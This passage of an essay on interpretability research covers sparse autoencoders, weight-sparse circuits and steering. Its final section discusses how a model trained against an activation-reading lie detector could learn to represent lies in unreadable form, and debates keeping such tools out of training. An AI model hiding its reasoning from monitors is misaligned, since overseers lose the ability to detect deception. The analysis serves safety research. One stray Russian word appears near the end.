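The tax stays constant as models grow only if both kinds of model improve at the same rate. If the interpretable model's loss fell as C^(−0.048) instead, the tax would grow by a third each time the ordinary model's compute grew a thousandfold. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in models with a built-in module of concepts, which shifted the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount over a thousandfold range of compute. Extrapolating from the small models predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11 nats. That is a good prediction, but the error is as large as the whole gap in the example above, so estimates of the tax could still be off by a factor of two or three.

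The ratio also leaves out the work of interpreting the model, which would come under the development tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of researcher time on each circuit they interpreted by hand, and they had chosen circuits that looked simple.

### Training normally and interpreting afterwards

The main alternative is to train an ordinary model and analyse it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If an interpretable model needs 100 times the compute of an ordinary one, this alternative needs the ordinary model's compute plus the compute to train and run the SAE. Users still get the original model.

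The drawback is that the SAE's explanation leaves out some of what the model uses. To measure how much, one can replace the activations at one point in the model with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much the loss rises. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports rises of 0.08 to 0.24 nats, depending on the model. For the ordinary model in the example, that would be equivalent to cutting its compute by a factor of two to ten. Users need not be affected, since the model can be deployed without the reconstruction.

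The more common measure, the share of variance in the activations that an SAE reproduces, can hide such gaps. Language models often have a few extremely large activations, which can put nearly all the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces only that direction can then score close to 100%. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

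The same direction makes it harder to identify the features that matter. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and ranked each SAE's features by how much the loss rose without them. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, although roughly half of all features did. Each SAE represented the dominant direction with a different set of features. Removing that direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards largely solved this problem. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top features then had a match. But the share for all features remained between 44% and 68%, so two SAEs can still give quite different lists of what a model represents.

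*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also questions whether common tests require an SAE to learn much. It compares fully trained SAEs with versions that have some parts frozen at random values. One version, whose feature directions could move only slightly from where they started, preserved the model's predictions about as well as a fully trained SAE.

Methods that trace computations rather than listing features can also mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that replaces a network's layers with sparse features connected across layers. In a toy network with a known algorithm, the tool could produce the right output while representing a computation of several successive steps as a sum of one-step computations, which gave a wrong explanation of how the network reached that output.

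These problems are the best argument for training models to be interpretable despite the drawbacks. In a weight-sparse model, researchers can study the connections the model itself uses, without a second network in between. But if the model needs 100 times as much compute, developers won't deploy it, and researchers would be studying a different model from the ones in use.

### Bridges between sparse and dense models

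Gao and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by training a weight-sparse model to follow the computation of an existing dense one. Before every attention layer and every MLP layer, a bridge translates between the two models' activations. Its encoder turns dense activations into sparse ones, and its decoder turns them back. The sparse model and the bridges train together on the sum of four losses:

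loss = text prediction + translation error + dense-to-sparse error + sparse-to-dense error

The last two terms come from hybrid runs. In a dense-to-sparse run, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. A sparse-to-dense run starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. In both cases, training pushes the predictions toward those of the dense model. The hybrid runs make it harder for the sparse model to imitate the dense model's answers by a completely different method, because the two have to be interchangeable at every layer.

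A bridge lets researchers test on the dense model what they learned from the sparse one. Gao and colleagues found a channel in a sparse model that recorded whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. They calculated how the channel would change if a double mark were replaced with a single one, used the bridge to translate that change, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

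Both tests used dense models with only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The hybrid runs also cross between the models only once. Ideally, training would cover every combination of sparse and dense layers, but L layers have 2^L combinations. Even if the two models matched perfectly at the crossings, they might still compute the same thing differently within a layer.

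Bridges don't remove the cost of training a sparse model either. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing it by having the sparse model cover only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals, instead of everything a frontier model can do. The cost would then be a one-off research expense, and users would run the ordinary model at the usual price.

### Predicting a failure from a circuit

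The best example so far of a return on this investment comes from a circuit that counts brackets. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end, while a flat list needs one. Gao and colleagues worked out how a weight-sparse model decides between them:

1. A few channels detect opening brackets.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the preceding text and uses the result as a measure of nesting depth.
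3. A second head compares the depth with a threshold. If it is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets.

The weak point is the averaging. Suppose the model classifies a list as nested when its average is above 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens (words or symbols) averages 0.1, and a nested list with two in ten averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens with still only two opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should mistake it for a flat one.

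Gao and colleagues tested this on the whole model, which failed on long nested lists in step with the fall in the depth signal. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. More surprisingly, ordinary dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, so reading a circuit in one model had revealed a weakness in others that nobody had interpreted.

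This is strong evidence that they understood the circuit, because the prediction was specific and concerned inputs they hadn't used to find it. It is weaker evidence that dense models count brackets the same way, because small models might do badly on long lists for several reasons. Testing lists of different lengths could also have exposed the failure without any knowledge of the circuit. The practical value of interpretability would be clearer if it led researchers to a failure that ordinary testing had missed.

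Some evidence also comes from natural language. Korznikov and colleagues traced how their sparse model predicts "eat" after a story in which a hungry character went looking for something. Setting a hunger unit to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely. They then extracted circuits for 15 more examples. In 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 units reached a faithfulness score of 0.95, and the median circuit had only 12.

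### Small circuits can be wrong

Circuit size measures how much there is to read, but a small circuit may still misrepresent what the full model does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication of the work on weight-sparse transformers, confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones, then tests whether those circuits are faithful to the full model.

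One test used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. A sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. A search can apparently create a new circuit by choosing which parts of a network to switch off.

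In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. All the examples used to find the circuits had one male and one female name, so matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender gave the same answers. On sentences with two names of the same gender, where only the first rule works, the full model was right 81% of the time. Many of the circuits were wrong nearly every time, so they must have been following the second rule.

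These failures come from the method for finding circuits, and they don't show that sparse training makes models harder to understand. The replication also set deleted activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Zeroing gave smaller circuits in the replication, but possibly less faithful ones. Gao and colleagues were partly protected against the problem because they checked that removing a circuit damages the full model. But they acknowledge that their circuits don't pass a stricter test, which requires that any supposedly irrelevant activation can be replaced with one from another input.

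Sparse weights don't guarantee simple decisions either. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned a trained vision transformer and measured the circuits behind its decisions about 100 kinds of object. With 70% of the weights removed, the rest divided much more cleanly into groups. The circuits contained about a third as many weights as before, but only because the whole network had fewer. They had slightly more nodes, which are what a person has to interpret.

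Zhang also retrained the original network for the same time without pruning it. This changed the selectivity of its units about as much as pruning did, so researchers who omit this control could mistake an effect of the extra training for an effect of sparsity. However, the results apply to pruning a finished model, and training with sparse weights from the start may give a network more opportunity to develop a different organisation.

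### When sparsity goes too far

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) report in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* that interpretable features collapse under extreme sparsity. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features to a small image network and gradually reduced the number active on each image from 500 to 50. By the end, 34% of the features never activated on a dataset of simple black-and-white shapes, and 63% never activated on coloured 3D scenes. With an L1 penalty instead of a fixed limit, the figures were 42% and 91%. Training for another 100 passes through the data reactivated almost none of these features.

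Meanwhile, a standard measure of how well the network separates the properties of a picture stayed roughly stable. Roy and colleagues conclude that such global measures can miss a collapse in individual features. But their measure describes the ten numbers the network uses to summarise each picture, and the features that died were in the SAE, so there was little reason to expect the measure to change.

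It is also unclear how much understanding was lost. The pictures varied in only five or six properties, such as shape, colour and position, so most of the 8,192 features were bound to be redundant. On the 3D scenes, the L1 penalty left 86 features each specialised for one property, which could still be enough to cover all six. The paper's tables also give inconsistent counts of the specialised features that survived on the simpler dataset, with 1,188 in one place and 328 in another. The dead features take up compute and represent nothing, but counting them doesn't show which concepts disappeared.

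### Do interpretable features give more control?

If interpretability scores track real understanding, they should predict how well people can use the features. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe features and predict their activity, much as Korznikov and colleagues did, and scored steering by having a language model judge whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

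They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of SAEs is in the same order in both, −1 if every pair is reversed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The result was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The link was stronger (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active features, with no clear link among those with 520 or more.

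Many features describe the input well but have little effect on the output. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, which more than doubled the average steering score in all three models. After selection, τ was −0.069, and Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not predict usefulness among the features that steer best.

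The calculation doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The first has the larger percentage gain, but the second scores higher both before and after selection. More interpretable SAEs could therefore still be better for steering. The interpretability scores also describe each SAE as a whole, so they don't show whether the selected features were easy to understand.

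The weak association before selection is more reliable evidence that an interpretability score is a poor guide to control. It is less informative about auditing, where a feature that shows what a model has detected can be useful even if changing the feature has no effect.

### Does training on a measure spoil it?

All these measures are proxies for understanding, and training directly on a proxy can weaken its connection to the real goal, an effect known as Goodhart's law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results on when the damage is serious. These results treat the measure as the goal plus an error. Optimising the measure remains useful if its extreme values come mostly from extreme success at the goal. If they come mostly from extreme errors, further optimisation achieves nothing and can make the real outcome worse.

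A selectivity regularizer, for example, rewards the polysemantic "apiary" unit described earlier as much as a unit that detects only bees. Softmax linear units may have had a similar problem if they hid some superposition in small activations.

People worry most about this when the measure is a detector of bad behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid triggering a lie detector that reads its activations. The model can learn to do this by lying less, or by representing lies in a form the detector can't read. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and people have since nicknamed the practice "the most forbidden technique". On this view, developers should keep interpretability tools out of training so that they can still use them to check the finished model.

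*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, an essay from 2026, accepts this argument for today's language models but says it depends on what the training can change. The essay's example is human compassion. Believing that a friend is suffering feels bad even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must in some sense read its beliefs. Yet people don't generally stop believing that their friends can suffer. According to the essay, this is because reward changes what people want, while a separate signal, whether their predictions come true, changes what they believe. If an AI system had the same separation, a detector could read its beliefs and influence its reward without directly training the beliefs to become unreadable.

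The separation wouldn't give complete protection. According to a later note in the essay, if the system happened to produce a deceptive plan that the detector missed, the reward would still reinforce it. It is also unclear how to build such a system, since a language model doesn't store beliefs and desires in separate places.

Training for interpretable units carries a different risk from training against a lie detector. A penalty on dense activations or connections applies equally to all of a model's computation, so it doesn't specifically reward hiding dishonest reasoning. The model can still meet the target in a way that doesn't help people understand it. This happens less easily when the target is weights of exactly zero, which carry no information, than when it is a selectivity score, which can reach the desired value without the network having the property it is meant to measure. A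 selectivity score can still be reliable, as it mostly was when Leavitt and Morcos checked their less selective networks for hidden selectivity.

The practical safeguard is to judge the result by something that training didn't optimise. For a weight-sparse model, that could be whether people can predict its mistakes on new inputs, as with the long lists. Another option is to train for something else that also makes features clearer. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compares the vision model DINOv2 with a version trained to match people's judgements of which pictures are similar. The второй version's features were significantly more interpretable. They also responded to smaller areas of the picture and looked less visually rich, so they may have captured less of its content.
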